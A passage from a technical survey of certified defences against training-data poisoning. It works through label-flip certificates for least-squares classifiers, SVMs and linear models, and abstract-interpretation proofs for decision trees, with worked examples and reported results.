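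For example, suppose a learner estimates a mean with the rule θ′ = 0.9θ + 0.1z, where z is the latest value. Clean values have mean 0 and variance 1, and one value in twenty comes from an attacker who can send anything between −10 and 10. The loss is the squared error, θ², which averages 0.05 without poison. An attacker who always sends 10 raises this average to 0.55, and one who watches θ and always pushes it further from zero raises it somewhat more. With λ(θ) = 7.3θ², the left side of the inequality never exceeds 0.71, so no strategy can raise the long-run average loss above 0.71.

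Bose and colleagues also derive a bound for linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss, but the simplifications they have to make loosen the bound. In tests on pairs of image classes with 1–5% poison, the loss under three kinds of attack always stayed below the bound. They applied the method to a linear model that predicts how people rate a language model's answers, and found that a poor choice of learning rate and weight penalty left the linear model vulnerable.

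As with the 2017 bound, the calculation requires the clean distribution. Bose and colleagues deal with this by tuning the learner on related tasks, such as telling the digit 4 from 9 before telling 1 from 7. The certificate also bounds only the long-run average loss, so the loss at a particular moment may be much higher. The proof assumes that each example has the same fixed chance of being poisoned, so it does not cover an attacker who can save up poisoned examples and send them in a burst.

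## Label-flip certificates for support vector machines and linear classifiers

Steinhardt and colleagues bound only the average loss, and only for attacks that insert examples. When an attacker can only flip labels, the features stay fixed, which makes it possible to prove how many flips a single prediction withstands. This is difficult because every flip changes the model. Researchers have addressed this by averaging over random flips, writing the SVM's training conditions into the attacker's optimization problem, or considering every linear classifier at once. FLORAL trains an SVM on simulated flips but does not prove how many flips a prediction withstands.

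### Voting over randomly flipped labels

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, flip each training label independently with probability q, train a model on the resulting data and record its prediction for the input. The smoothed classifier predicts the label that this procedure is most likely to produce, and p is the probability that it produces that label.

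An attacker's flip has a limited effect on p, because the noise could have produced the same labels without it. Suppose the noise flips each label with probability q = 0.1. Any pattern in which it flips label 7 has a factor of 0.1 in its probability. If the attacker has already flipped label 7, the same labels result when the noise leaves it unchanged, and the factor becomes 0.9. One flip therefore makes no set of noisy labels more than nine times as likely. A losing label with 5% of the vote can reach at most 45%, so the prediction does not change. The winner is safe against one flip if its share exceeds 1 − 1/18, or about 94.4%.

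For r flips, a count over all the patterns gives the exact threshold, but the count can be expensive. The published algorithm uses a simpler formula, based on a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The prediction is safe against r flips if

r ≤ −ln(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) · ln((1 − q)/q)].

At q = 0.1 the formula's denominator is 3.52, so the formula requires a share of about 99.3% to certify one flip, while the exact threshold is 94.4%. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that at q = 0.4, for the same share, the exact threshold certifies about twice as many flips as the formula.

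More noise makes the denominator smaller, so the same share certifies more flips. With a share of 99%, the formula certifies 19 flips at q = 0.4 and none at q = 0.1. But more noise also corrupts the labels the models learn from, which lowers the share.

### Why least squares needs no retraining

Estimating p would normally mean training thousands of models. A least-squares classifier makes this unnecessary. With labels 0 and 1 and a penalty λ on large weights, it gives the input x the score

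Σᵢ vᵢ yᵢ, where v = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x,

and predicts 1 if the score is at least ½. The matrix X holds the training features, one row per example, and I is the identity matrix. The numbers vᵢ depend on the features but not on the labels. Changing label i from 1 to 0 therefore lowers the score by exactly vᵢ, whatever the other labels are.

Under random flips the score is a sum of independent terms, and a Chernoff bound limits the chance that such a sum lands far from its average. The chance that a noisy model predicts 0 is at most

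the minimum over t > 0 of e^(t/2) · Πᵢ E[e^(−t·vᵢ·yᵢ)],

where E averages over the two values the noise can give label i. A few steps of a standard numerical method find the best t. This gives a guaranteed lower bound on p, which goes into the formula for r. The defender samples no models, so the certificate is deterministic.

Sampling could not achieve the same radii. If q = 0.3 and 10,000 sampled models all agree, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that the losing share is below about 0.07%, which gives a radius of eight flips under the formula. The Chernoff bound can show that the losing share is hundreds of orders of magnitude smaller, which gives radii above 1,000 flips at the same q.

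The resulting radius can still be well below the true one. Suppose eleven training examples, all labelled 1, have the same single feature as the input, and there is no penalty. Each vᵢ is 1/11, so a noisy model predicts 1 if at least six of its labels are 1. At q = 0.1 the true losing share is 0.03%, but the Chernoff bound gives 0.36%, and the formula certifies one flip. The exact threshold would certify two flips using the Chernoff bound and three using the true share. The smoothed classifier withstands five, since six of the eleven labels would still be 1. The gap between three and five arises because the proof uses only the vote share, so it has to hold for any learner that could have produced that share.

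### Certified accuracies

The table shows the pointwise certified accuracy, in per cent, that Rosenfeld and colleagues report. For each dataset, it uses the noise level with the highest certified accuracy at 100 label flips.

| Dataset | Training examples | q | 1 flip | 10 flips | 100 flips | Constant prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | 0.3 | 94.0 | 93.2 | 89.2 | 50 |
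| MNIST, ten digits | 60,000 | 0.0125 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 52.1 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.012 | 71.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 | 10 |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 0.0001 | 89.5 | 86.7 | 51.7 | 50 |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 0.01 | 62.8 | 59.8 | 53.9 | 50 |

Against 100 flips, the certificates for Dogfish and IMDB guarantee little more accuracy than a constant prediction, which no flips can change. On MNIST-1-7, the best choice of q depends on the number of flips. At q = 0.3, certified accuracy falls to 40.9% at 2,000 flips, below that of the constant model. At q = 0.475, it is still 63.8% at 2,000 flips, but only 72.9% at a single flip.

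Undefended models did much worse than smoothed ones at large attack budgets. On MNIST-1-7, simple attacks with 1,000 flips per test image left an undefended classifier with 15.0% accuracy, while the smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 57.3% at q = 0.3. On Dogfish, 25 flips left the undefended classifier with 0.5% accuracy, compared with a certified accuracy of 80.8% for the smoothed one. At 100 flips on MNIST-1-7, the undefended classifier's accuracy was 91.6%, slightly above the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy, but a better attack might have lowered the undefended classifier's score.

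The proof needs the vᵢ to be independent of the training labels. For MNIST-1-7 the features come from a neural network trained on the other eight digits, and for Dogfish from one trained on photographs of neither dogs nor fish, so neither network used the labels under attack. But Rosenfeld and colleagues set the penalty λ with a formula that includes the error of an ordinary least-squares fit to the training labels. Flipping a label changes that error, and so slightly changes λ and every vᵢ. Strictly, the guarantee holds only if the defender fixes λ in some other way, for example on separate trusted data.

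This learner also has a simpler certificate that uses no noise. Each flip moves the ordinary least-squares score by a known amount, so the defender can sort the examples by how far their flips would move the score towards the other label, then add up the largest moves until the prediction changes. With the eleven identical examples, this gives the true radius of five. Rosenfeld and colleagues flip labels in the same order to attack their smoothed classifier. On MNIST-1-7, the accuracy left after this attack was less than 10 percentage points above the certified accuracy. The smoothed classifier can also be almost the same as the ordinary one. For example, at q = 0.0001 with the 1,800 examples of Dogfish, about 84% of the noisy training sets contain no flip.

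### An exact certificate for the SVM

An SVM's score is also a weighted sum of labels, but the weights αᵢ change when the labels do. Take the earlier SVM trained with C = 1 on examples at −1, 1 and 5, this time without the offset b. It again learns f(x) = x, and the point at 5 has a weight of 0, so a sort based on these original weights would miss the effect of flipping that point's label. If an attacker flips it, training gives f(x) = −0.2x, which reverses every prediction. The point's weight rises to 0.44, and the two inner points become error support vectors with the full weight of 1.

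Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, solve for the labels and the weights together. Their method, LabelCert, applies to SVMs without an offset and with any kernel K. For an input that the SVM currently labels +1, the attacker's problem is to

minimise Σᵢ αᵢ ỹᵢ K(xᵢ, x) over ỹ, where α solves the SVM's dual problem for the labels ỹ,

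and ỹ differs from the observed labels y in at most r places. If the minimum is above zero, no set of r flips changes the prediction. As with the attacks on SVMs, one optimisation problem sits inside another.

The conversion to a single problem starts from the optimality conditions for the three groups of training examples. Because the dual is convex, a set of weights solves it if and only if ỹᵢ f(xᵢ) is at least 1 for every reserve point (weight 0), equal to 1 for every margin support vector, and at most 1 for every error support vector (weight C).

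These conditions can replace the instruction to train the SVM. The solver then searches for the lowest-scoring combination of labels, groups and weights that satisfies the conditions.

The conditions still contain products of unknowns, such as αᵢỹᵢ, which make the problem hard for standard solvers. Because ỹᵢ can only be 1 or −1, linear inequalities can express the product exactly. LabelCert introduces a variable zᵢ for it and requires

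−αᵢ ≤ zᵢ ≤ αᵢ and αᵢ − C(1 − ỹᵢ) ≤ zᵢ ≤ C(1 + ỹᵢ) − αᵢ.

The four inequalities force zᵢ = αᵢ when ỹᵢ = 1 and zᵢ = −αᵢ when ỹᵢ = −1. The same method handles the products ỹᵢzⱼ that appear when ỹᵢ f(xᵢ) is expanded in the conditions.

Two switches, each either 0 or 1, record each example's group. A switch s can turn a condition on or off through an inequality such as u ≤ M·s, where u is the amount by which an example's score exceeds the margin. If s = 0, u must be zero. If s = 1, the inequality has no effect, provided M is at least as large as u can ever be. In many two-level problems nobody knows a safe value for M, and a value that is too small would exclude real attacks. For the SVM, no training example's score can exceed C·Σⱼ|K(xᵢ, xⱼ)| in absolute value, so Sabanayagam and colleagues can calculate a safe M from the kernel.

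The result is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear and some of the variables must be whole numbers. LabelCert has three such variables per training example, one for the label and two for the group. The certificate is exact because no step uses an approximation. If the minimum is positive, the prediction is robust. If it is negative, the solver has found a set of flips that changes the prediction. For the three-point SVM and a budget of one, this set contains only the flip at 5. LabelCert counts a score of exactly zero as a failure.

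A collective certificate adds a 0-or-1 variable for each test input to indicate whether that input's prediction changes. The solver then maximises the number of changed predictions under a single set of label flips shared by all test inputs.

### What exactness costs

The time needed to solve a MILP can grow exponentially with the number of integer variables. Sabanayagam and colleagues used 10 labelled training examples per class for most datasets and 20 for one. Certifying a single two-class prediction took from a few seconds to minutes. Collective certificates for 50 test inputs took 4.2 hours on average, and in rare cases up to three days.

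The method was developed for neural networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. Training an infinitely wide network of this kind is equivalent to training an SVM with a particular kernel, the neural tangent kernel. The equivalence is only approximate for networks of finite width, but an SVM that uses the kernel directly does not need this approximation. The paper also includes a test with a plain linear kernel.

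Pointwise and collective certificates differed greatly in these experiments. On a two-class citation dataset with 20 training labels, four flips were enough to change any single prediction under every kernel tested. But under one of the kernels, no single set of four flips could change more than 56.4% of the predictions, so 43.6% were collectively certified. The certified share was still 43.6% at five flips and 41.6% at six, then dropped to 8.4% at ten. Sabanayagam and colleagues do not know what causes this plateau. The best attack at these budgets may push nearly all predictions into one class, which would leave predictions already in that class unchanged.

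The certificate also treats C as fixed, although in the experiments it was chosen by cross-validation on the same labels an attacker could flip. This is the same gap as with λ, and the defender can close it the same way.

### A small C turns the search into a sort

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, say that LabelCert is practical only up to a few hundred training examples. Their successor to it, ScaLabelCert, computes an exact certificate in polynomial time under certain conditions, and they use it to strengthen certificates for voting ensembles. A small C is enough to make the problem easy because of the three groups.

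No weight can exceed C, so C·Σⱼ|K(xᵢ, xⱼ)| limits the score of training example i whatever the labels are. If C is so small that this limit is below 1 for every example, no example can reach the margin. All of them are then error support vectors with weight C, before and after any set of flips. The SVM's score becomes

f(x) = C · Σᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x),

a vote in which each training example counts in proportion to its similarity to the input. Flipping a label reverses the sign of that example's contribution and leaves all the others alone.

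Suppose seven training examples have contributions, divided by C, of 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, −1 and −2. They add up to 8, so the SVM predicts +1. Flipping a label subtracts twice its contribution from the sum, so the flipped contributions must total more than 4 to make the sum negative. One flip is not enough, because flipping a 3, the largest contribution, still leaves a sum of 2. Flipping both 3s gives −4, so the exact minimum is two flips and the certified radius is 1. In general, the defender finds the minimum by adding up contributions, starting from the largest, until they exceed half the total.

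The restriction on C is severe. In the three-point example with a linear kernel, the largest value of Σⱼ|K(xᵢ, xⱼ)| is 5 + 5 + 25 = 35, so C must be below 1/35 instead of 1. A Gaussian kernel never exceeds 1, so with n training examples any C below 1/n is small enough. This bound is 0.001 for 1,000 examples and about 0.000017 for MNIST's 60,000. If most examples are dissimilar, the sums are smaller and C can be larger.

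A defender with a limited budget can relax the condition. Setting every dual weight to C still solves the dual as long as no training example lies beyond the margin, so the defender only needs to check that this holds for every set of up to r label flips. The defender can do this check by sorting too, one training example at a time.

Within this range the SVM no longer concentrates on examples near the boundary, and C has no effect on the predictions because it only scales the score. With a linear kernel, distant points dominate the score. At x = 1, the three-point SVM gets contributions of 1, 1 and 5, so flipping the label of the point at 5 changes the prediction and the radius is 0. Whether restricting C to this range hurts accuracy depends on the data. In the LabelCert experiments, cross-validation chose values of C from 0.0001 to 10.

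A large training set is much less of an obstacle once the weights are fixed. Each prediction needs only one kernel value per training example and a sort, although checking the condition on C requires a kernel value for every pair of examples. Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe ScaLabelCert as the first exact certificate for neural networks under poisoning that scales to common image benchmarks. They also extend it to kernel regression, the kernel version of least squares, where the weights never depend on the labels. Sorting therefore gives the exact answer for a two-class prediction at any penalty strength.

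### Bounds for every linear classifier

Each of these certificates applies to one known learner. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who knows only that the victim will train some linear classifier. They define a training set's robustness r for a given test input as the smallest number of label flips after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the input the label the attacker wants.

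The flipped labels are then that classifier's predictions. So r is also the smallest number of mistakes on the original training labels made by any linear classifier that gives the input the attacker's label. The certified radius would be r − 1.

Gupta and colleagues argue that deciding whether r is below a given number is NP-complete. A proposed solution to such a problem is easy to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in polynomial time. Their proof translates vertex cover, a known NP-complete problem, into a poisoning problem. The task in vertex cover is to find a small set of points in a graph that includes at least one end of every line.

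The translation gives every point of the graph its own feature and adds one shared feature. Each feature is either 0 or 1.

| Item | Features switched on | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Training example for a point | The point's own | −1 |
| Training example for a line | Those of its two ends, and the shared one | +1 |
| Test input | The shared one | The attacker wants −1 |

A classifier without an offset gives the test input −1 only if its weight on the shared feature is negative. A line's example can then keep its label of +1 only if at least one end of the line has a positive weight, and a point can have a positive weight only if its own label is flipped to +1. The flipped points must therefore include an end of every line whose label is unchanged. Flipping a line's label also takes one flip, but flipping one of its ends instead may account for other lines as well. The minimum number of flips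 is therefore the size of the smallest vertex cover, which is two for a triangle.

The theorem allows an offset, but the published proof overlooks its effect. With every weight set to 2 and the offset to −3, the examples for points and the test input each have one feature on and score −1, while the examples for lines have three on and score 3. This classifier fits every original label and classifies the test input as −1, so the attacker needs no flips for any graph. Adding examples with every feature off and the label +1 to the training set repairs the proof, provided there are more of them than points. A negative offset then requires more flips than any vertex cover, and the original argument works again.

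This hardness does not conflict with the fast certificate for SVMs with a small C, because that certificate applies to one learner whose weights are fixed, whereas r depends on the best of all linear classifiers.

### Bounding r from both sides

Since computing r exactly is slow, Gupta and colleagues built a tool, RobustRange, that gives lower and upper bounds on it. For the lower bound, the tool randomly splits the training set into between 20 and 1,000 parts. In each part, it uses a MILP to find the fewest mistakes a linear classifier can make while giving the attacker's prediction, and adds up the results. Any single classifier that gives this prediction makes at least that many mistakes in each part, so the sum cannot exceed r.

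The sum may be far too low, because each part can use a different classifier. With d features, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels on up to d + 1 points, including the test input. A part with fewer than d examples can therefore usually be fitted without mistakes, so it adds nothing to the bound. Five of the 15 datasets represent text by 768 features from a language model, and their parts contained fewer than 768 examples. The average lower bound was below 1 for four of these five datasets.

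For the upper bound, RobustRange adds copies of the test input with the attacker's label to the training set until they outnumber the original examples by one, then trains an ordinary linear classifier. If this classifier gives the input the attacker's label, the tool counts its mistakes on the original examples. Flipping those labels produces a training set that the classifier fits perfectly, so r cannot exceed this count. The tool trains ten classifiers this way and keeps the lowest count. The whole procedure took less than two minutes per test input on average.

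The upper bound comes with a list of labels, which Gupta and colleagues suggest people could use to contest a decision. In one case, the list had only two labels, few enough for a person to check by eye. Changing those labels from 0 to 4 on two training images of a handwritten 0 made a linear classifier classify a test image of a 0 as a 4.

On Census Income, which has 80,136 training examples, the lower bound averages 87 flips and the upper bound 2,542. Only 15% of the test inputs have a lower bound above zero, and 5% have one above 500, so a minority of inputs accounts for the lower bound's average. The median lower bound is 0, which means that for a typical input the tool does not establish that the attacker needs even one flip.

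### Learners that do not fit every label

The definition of r requires a classifier that fits every poisoned label, but real learners seldom fit them all. In the threat model of Gupta and colleagues, the victim only minimises a loss, but they chose the stricter definition because the attacker does not know which loss. It is therefore unclear whether r protects a soft-margin SVM, which tolerates mistakes, when no line separates the data.

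The definition can overstate the true radius for an SVM. Suppose 101 training examples all have the same single feature, 1, and 51 of them are labelled +1 and 50 are labelled −1. Such ties are common in tables with coarse columns, where people with identical entries have different outcomes. The SVM must give identical examples the same prediction, so it follows the majority and predicts +1 everywhere, including for a test input at 2. Flipping one label from +1 to −1 changes the majority, and the SVM then predicts −1 everywhere. But r is 50, because a linear classifier that gives the test input −1 must either label all the training examples +1, which makes 50 mistakes, or label them all −1, which makes 51. The definition therefore implies a radius of 49, although the true radius is 0 because one flip changes the prediction.

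Published results support this. IP-Relabel, an earlier method by Yang and others, uses knowledge of the learner and its loss to look for a small set of flips that changes the learner's prediction. On a sentiment dataset of 6,920 sentences with word-based features, the sets it proposed averaged 67 flips and produced the desired prediction 61% of the time. RobustRange's upper bound on the same data averaged 1,758. The true r could be lower than 1,758, but probably no linear classifier makes only 67 mistakes on such data.

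The definition can also understate robustness. When Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels behind the upper bound on Census Income and retrained, they got the desired prediction only 33% of the time. A classifier that fits all the poisoned labels existed in each case, but training often produced a different one.

A correction makes the lower bound valid for learners that leave mistakes. If the poisoned model gives the test input the attacker's label, it makes at least r mistakes on the original labels. Each of these is either a mistake on the poisoned labels too or the result of a flip. Hence

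number of flips ≥ r − e,

where e is the number of mistakes the model makes on its own poisoned training set. In the example with 101 examples, r and e are both 50, so the corrected bound is zero. On Census Income, the classifiers behind the upper bound misclassified about 3% of the training examples. A soft-margin learner with a similar error rate would have an e of about 2,400, which is far more than the average lower bound of 87 and leaves no guarantee for most inputs.

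## Certificates for decision trees

The certificates for SVMs and linear classifiers use a score that adds up the contributions of the training examples. A decision tree has no such score, so a proof has to follow the learning algorithm through every choice it could make on any training set in the perturbation set. Drews and colleagues wrote a program, Antidote, that does this for an ordinary tree learner without changing it.

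Their running example has 13 training points with a single feature x. The points at 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 and 10 are white, and those at 0, 4, 11, 12, 13 and 14 are black. A one-question tree splits on "is x at most 10?", which puts seven white points and two black ones on one side and four black points on the other. It therefore predicts white for an input of 5. If an attacker inserted up to two of the points, the clean training set is one of the 92 sets obtained by deleting at most two points. Training a tree on each of these sets would show whether the prediction is robust. With 1,000 examples and up to ten insertions, this check would require about 10²³ trees.

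### One description for many training sets

Antidote uses abstract interpretation, a technique for proving facts about computer programs. The analyst runs a program once on a description that covers many inputs. Each step turns one description into another, which must include every result that can occur but may also include some that cannot. So if everything in the final description has some property, every actual result has it too.

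Here the program is the tree learner and its input is a training set. The description is a pair (T, n), which stands for every set obtained by deleting at most n examples from T. For the 13 points, (T, 2) covers all 92 sets. For the 13,007 images of MNIST-1-7, (T, 64) covers more than 10¹⁷⁴ sets and takes no more memory than (T, 1).

To choose a question, the learner gives each candidate the score

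size of group 1 × impurity of group 1 + size of group 2 × impurity of group 2,

and takes the lowest. The impurity is the Gini impurity, Σ p(1 − p), where p runs over the class shares in the group. For "is x at most 10?" the score is 9 × 0.35 + 4 × 0 = 3.1. The next best question, "is x at most 11?", scores 4.2.

Antidote calculates the same quantities as intervals. Suppose a group has N examples, c of them in a given class, and the attacker may have inserted up to n. Without the inserted examples, the group would have between max(0, c − n) and c examples of that class, out of a total between N − n and N. Dividing the first interval by the second gives an interval for the class share. The shares give an interval for the impurity, and the impurities and group sizes give an interval for the score.

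The learner's choice may now depend on which examples the attacker inserted, so Antidote keeps a set of candidate questions. It finds the lowest upper end among the questions' score ranges and discards any question whose range starts above that value. If three questions have scores of 2 to 4, 3 to 6 and 5 to 7, Antidote keeps the first two and can discard the third, because the first has a lower score on every training set in the description. When two questions tie, Antidote keeps both, so the proof doesn't depend on how the learner breaks ties.

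### Following one input

A tree of depth 4 can have 15 questions and 16 leaves, but an input passes through at most four of the questions. The learner chooses each of these four using only the training examples whose answers to the earlier questions match the input's. The rest of the tree has no effect on the prediction, so Antidote tracks only the examples that follow the same path as the input and never represents a whole tree.

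After a question, Antidote keeps only the examples on the same side as the input. The number of possible deletions becomes the smaller of n and the size of this group. For the input 5 and the question "is x at most 10?", the pair (13 points, 2) becomes (9 points, 2), because both inserted points may be among the 9.

The learner stops early if all the remaining examples have the same label, which may happen for only some of the training sets in a pair. Among the nine points, deleting both black ones leaves seven white ones. Antidote then has to consider both a learner that stops with those seven and no deletions left, and one that carries on. Similarly, it has to account for a question with so few examples on one side that deletions could remove them all.

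When the path reaches its maximum depth, Antidote certifies a class as the prediction if the lower bound on its share is above the upper bound on every other class's share. For the nine points and two deletions, the white share is between 5/9 and 1 and the black share is between 0 and 2/7, so the prediction is white whichever two points the attacker inserted.

### Where the intervals are too wide

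The lower end of 5/9 is too pessimistic. A group that has lost two white points has only seven members, so the true minimum is 5/7. This is the mismatch of numerator and denominator described earlier. Drews and colleagues avoided it in their experiments by computing the class shares exactly. They kept ordinary interval arithmetic for the impurity and the score, which therefore have the same weakness.

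This weakness alone makes the proof fail in their own example. Even with exact class shares, the calculation gives the score of "is x at most 10?" a range of 0 to 5.1. The true range is 0 to 3.1, because a group with w white and b black points adds 2wb/(w + b) to the score, and deleting points can only lower that amount. For "is x at most 4?", the calculated range is 1.3 to 13.8 and the true range is 4 to 6.4. The calculation allows the group of points with x at most 4 to have an impurity as high as 1.33, although Gini impurity with two classes never exceeds 0.5.

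The true ranges of the two questions do not overlap, but the intervals do, so Antidote has to keep "is x at most 4?" as a candidate. That question puts the input 5 in a group of four white and four black points, where two deletions can give either colour a majority. The prediction withstands two insertions, but these formulas cannot prove it.

The problem shrinks as the training set grows relative to n. If each of the 13 points stood for 100 examples, the best question would score between 308 and 313 after two deletions, and every other question would score above 400. Antidote would keep only the best question, find a group of 700 white and 200 black examples, and certify the prediction.

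### Joining branches or keeping them apart

If several candidate questions survive, the input may end up in several different groups. The cheapest way to continue is to join them into one pair. For (T₁, n₁) and (T₂, n₂), the new set is the union of T₁ and T₂, and the new number of deletions is

the larger of |T₁ \ T₂| + n₂ and |T₂ \ T₁| + n₁,

where |T₁ \ T₂| is the number of examples in T₁ but not in T₂. The sums are necessary because getting from the union back to a training set described by the first pair means deleting everything that belongs only to T₂, then up to n₁ examples more.

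Joining works well only when the groups are nearly the same. Drews and colleagues illustrate this with nine points from 0 to 10, an input of 4, one possible insertion and two candidate questions, "is x at most 3?" and "is x at most 4?". The first question groups the input with the points at 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and the second groups it with those at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The groups share only the point at 4, so joining them gives back all nine points and raises the number of possible deletions from one to five.

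A join can make a proof fail even when it would succeed for each group separately. Suppose two candidate questions lead to groups with no examples in common, each with seven white and three black examples, and the attacker inserted at most one example. White wins in both groups, by at least six to three. The joined group has 14 white and six black examples and allows up to 11 deletions, so it includes a set with three white and six black examples, where black wins.

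Antidote can avoid this problem by keeping a list of separate pairs and following each one down the tree. It certifies the prediction if every pair ends with the same winning class. Keeping the pairs separate is never less precise than joining them, but the list can grow with every question. If ten candidates survive at each of four levels, the list reaches 10,000 pairs.

### What Antidote certified

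Drews and colleagues tested Antidote on two small medical datasets, the Iris flower measurements, and two versions of MNIST-1-7. The "real" version keeps each pixel's grey level, and the "binary" version rounds each pixel to black or white. They ran both the joined and the separate versions of Antidote on 100 randomly chosen test images, with a one-hour limit per run.

With grey levels and trees of depth 2, which classify 97.6% of the test images correctly, they certified 38 of the 100 predictions against 64 inserted images, or about 0.5% of the training set. An image counted as certified if either version succeeded. These 38 took about 800 seconds each on average. For one image of a 7, they certified the prediction against 192 insertions, about 1.5% of the training set. The other 62 images are not necessarily vulnerable to 64 insertions, because a run also failed if it exceeded the time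 limit or the available memory.

On the binary images, at depth 3 and 64 insertions, keeping branches separate certified 52 images, and joining them certified 15. But the separate version took 32 seconds on average and 1,650 megabytes of memory, against 0.7 seconds and 150 megabytes for the joined one. At depth 4 and 128 insertions, the separate version always ran out of time, while the joined version certified one image. Drews and colleagues suggest joining some branches and keeping others separate, but they didn't build a version that does this.

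Certification takes much longer for deeper trees because every level multiplies the candidates. For the binary images and 64 insertions, the separate version's average time rose from 0.3 seconds at depth 1 to 0.5 at depth 2, 32 at depth 3 and 933 at depth 4. *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (Vos, Vos and colleagues, 2023) summarises these experiments as showing that at depth 4, four poisoned examples are often enough to reduce the guaranteed accuracy to zero. The guaranteed accuracy is higher for the binary digits, but they have many training examples and only simple questions.

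A deeper tree can be easier to certify than a shallower one. At depth 1, the tree for the Iris data has a leaf split evenly between two species, so a single inserted training example could decide the prediction for every input that reaches it. At depth 2, another question separates the two species, and Antidote can certify many of these predictions.

Grey-level pixels complicate certification more than tree depth does. A black-or-white pixel allows only one split, but for a numerical feature the learner considers a threshold halfway between each pair of neighbouring training values. Deleting an example can make two other values neighbours and so create a new threshold. If the training values include 3, 4 and 7, the thresholds include 3.5 and 5.5, and deleting the 4 creates a threshold of 5. With n deletions, each feature may have about (n + 1) times as many possible thresholds as there are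 training examples.

To avoid listing every possible threshold, Antidote uses one symbolic question for each pair of neighbouring values, such as "is x at most some number between 4 and 7?". The answer is yes for an input of 4 or less, no for 7 or more, and "maybe" in between. After a "maybe", Antidote has to follow both branches, which keeps the proof sound but makes it slower and less precise. At depth 3 with grey levels, every run of the separate version exceeded an hour, even when the budget was only 0.05% of the training set, or about six images.

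### Missing records and wrong labels

Antidote considers only deletions from the observed data, so it protects against inserted examples but not against flipped labels or withheld records. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021) extended it to cover both in *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*. They were concerned with biased data as well as attackers. For example, a lender's records may contain applications that prejudiced staff wrongly rejected, and a survey may have skipped poor neighbourhoods. A worst-case proof also covers these errors, even though nobody planned them to change a particular prediction.

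The new program, Antidote-P, keeps most of the original method but replaces the formulas for the class shares. The table gives the formulas for a group of N examples, c of them in the class, with up to k faults. They assume that the group has at least k examples in the class and at least k outside it. The last column applies them to the group of seven white and two black points with two faults.

| Possible fault | How the clean set differs | Lowest share | Highest share | White share |
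|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake records | Up to k examples fewer | (c − k)/(N − k) | c/(N − k) | 5/7 to 1 |
| Missing records | Up to k examples more | c/(N + k) | (c + k)/(N + k) | 7/11 to 9/11 |
| Flipped labels | Up to k labels different | (c − k)/N | (c + k)/N | 5/9 to 1 |

Missing records could have any features, so there may be infinitely many possible clean sets, but the formula depends only on the number of missing records and their labels. Each of the three formulas is exact for the share it describes, although the later steps of the calculation are not exact.

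Meyer and colleagues also allow several kinds of fault at once. They add the missing records first, then flip labels, then delete fake records, because this order produces the largest perturbation set. The second step can flip the label of a record added in the first. The combined formula is sound, but the range it gives can be wider than necessary.

A user can also restrict the faults to one group of people. In the paper's example, an employer has records of nine past applicants, and the tree accepts anyone who scored more than 3 on a test. Of the five past applicants who scored above 3, the employer accepted four and rejected one, who was Black. If the only suspected fault is that the employer wrongly rejected at most one Black applicant, the share accepted among high scorers is between 4/5 and 1, so correcting the fault can only strengthen the prediction for a new high scorer. If any one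 label might be wrong, the share could also fall to 3/5.

### Certification rates

Meyer and colleagues tested Antidote-P on three datasets about people: Adult Income (32,561 training examples), COMPAS (4,629), which concerns predictions of reoffending, and Drug Consumption (1,262). They used trees of depth 2 for Adult Income and depth 1 for the other two, since deeper trees were hardly more accurate. The table gives the percentage of test inputs whose predictions they certified, for faults in different percentages of the training set. A dash means the program exceeded its memory limit of 96 gigabytes.

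| Dataset | Possible fault | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Missing records | 86.9 | 72.8 | 60.9 | – |
| Adult Income | Flipped labels | 72.9 | 70.2 | 34.8 | – |
| Adult Income | Flipped labels, only women with a negative label | 97.0 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 25.8 |
| COMPAS | Missing records | 81.9 | 52.9 | 45.3 | 9.2 |
| COMPAS | Flipped labels | 71.5 | 47.8 | 20.6 | 3.0 |
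| COMPAS | Flipped labels, only Black people with a positive label | 81.9 | 71.5 | 50.5 | 24.2 |
| Drug Consumption | Missing records | 94.5 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 85.1 |
| Drug Consumption | Flipped labels | 94.5 | 94.5 | 92.1 | 7.1 |

These figures include wrong predictions, so they are not certified accuracies. The COMPAS tree is right only 64% of the time. A budget of 0.2% is also about 65 people in Adult Income but only two or three in Drug Consumption.

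Meyer and colleagues suggest that the rates depend on how well the best question at the root separates the classes. COMPAS fits this explanation, since it has the worst separation of the three datasets and the lowest rates. But Drug Consumption has higher rates than Adult Income, even though its best question separates the classes less cleanly. The smaller number of faults and the shallower tree are more likely reasons for that difference.

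A proof that a prediction withstands n fake and n missing records also covers n label flips, but fewer predictions can be certified this way. On COMPAS, Meyer and colleagues certified 71.5% of predictions against label flips in 0.1% of the data, but only about half against 0.1% missing records combined with 0.1% fake ones.

For comparison with linear classifiers, they also used Antidote-P to certify depth-2 trees on the binary version of MNIST-1-7. The rate was 63% for 91 flipped labels (0.7%) and 38% for 130 (1%). The smoothed linear classifier of Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 89.2% against 100 flips on the same digits. The comparison is rough because the linear classifier used features from a neural network trained on other digits. The linear method also had an easier task, since it could calculate how much each label contributes to the score, whereas Antidote-P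 has to allow for a different tree after every set of flips.

### Cost and depth

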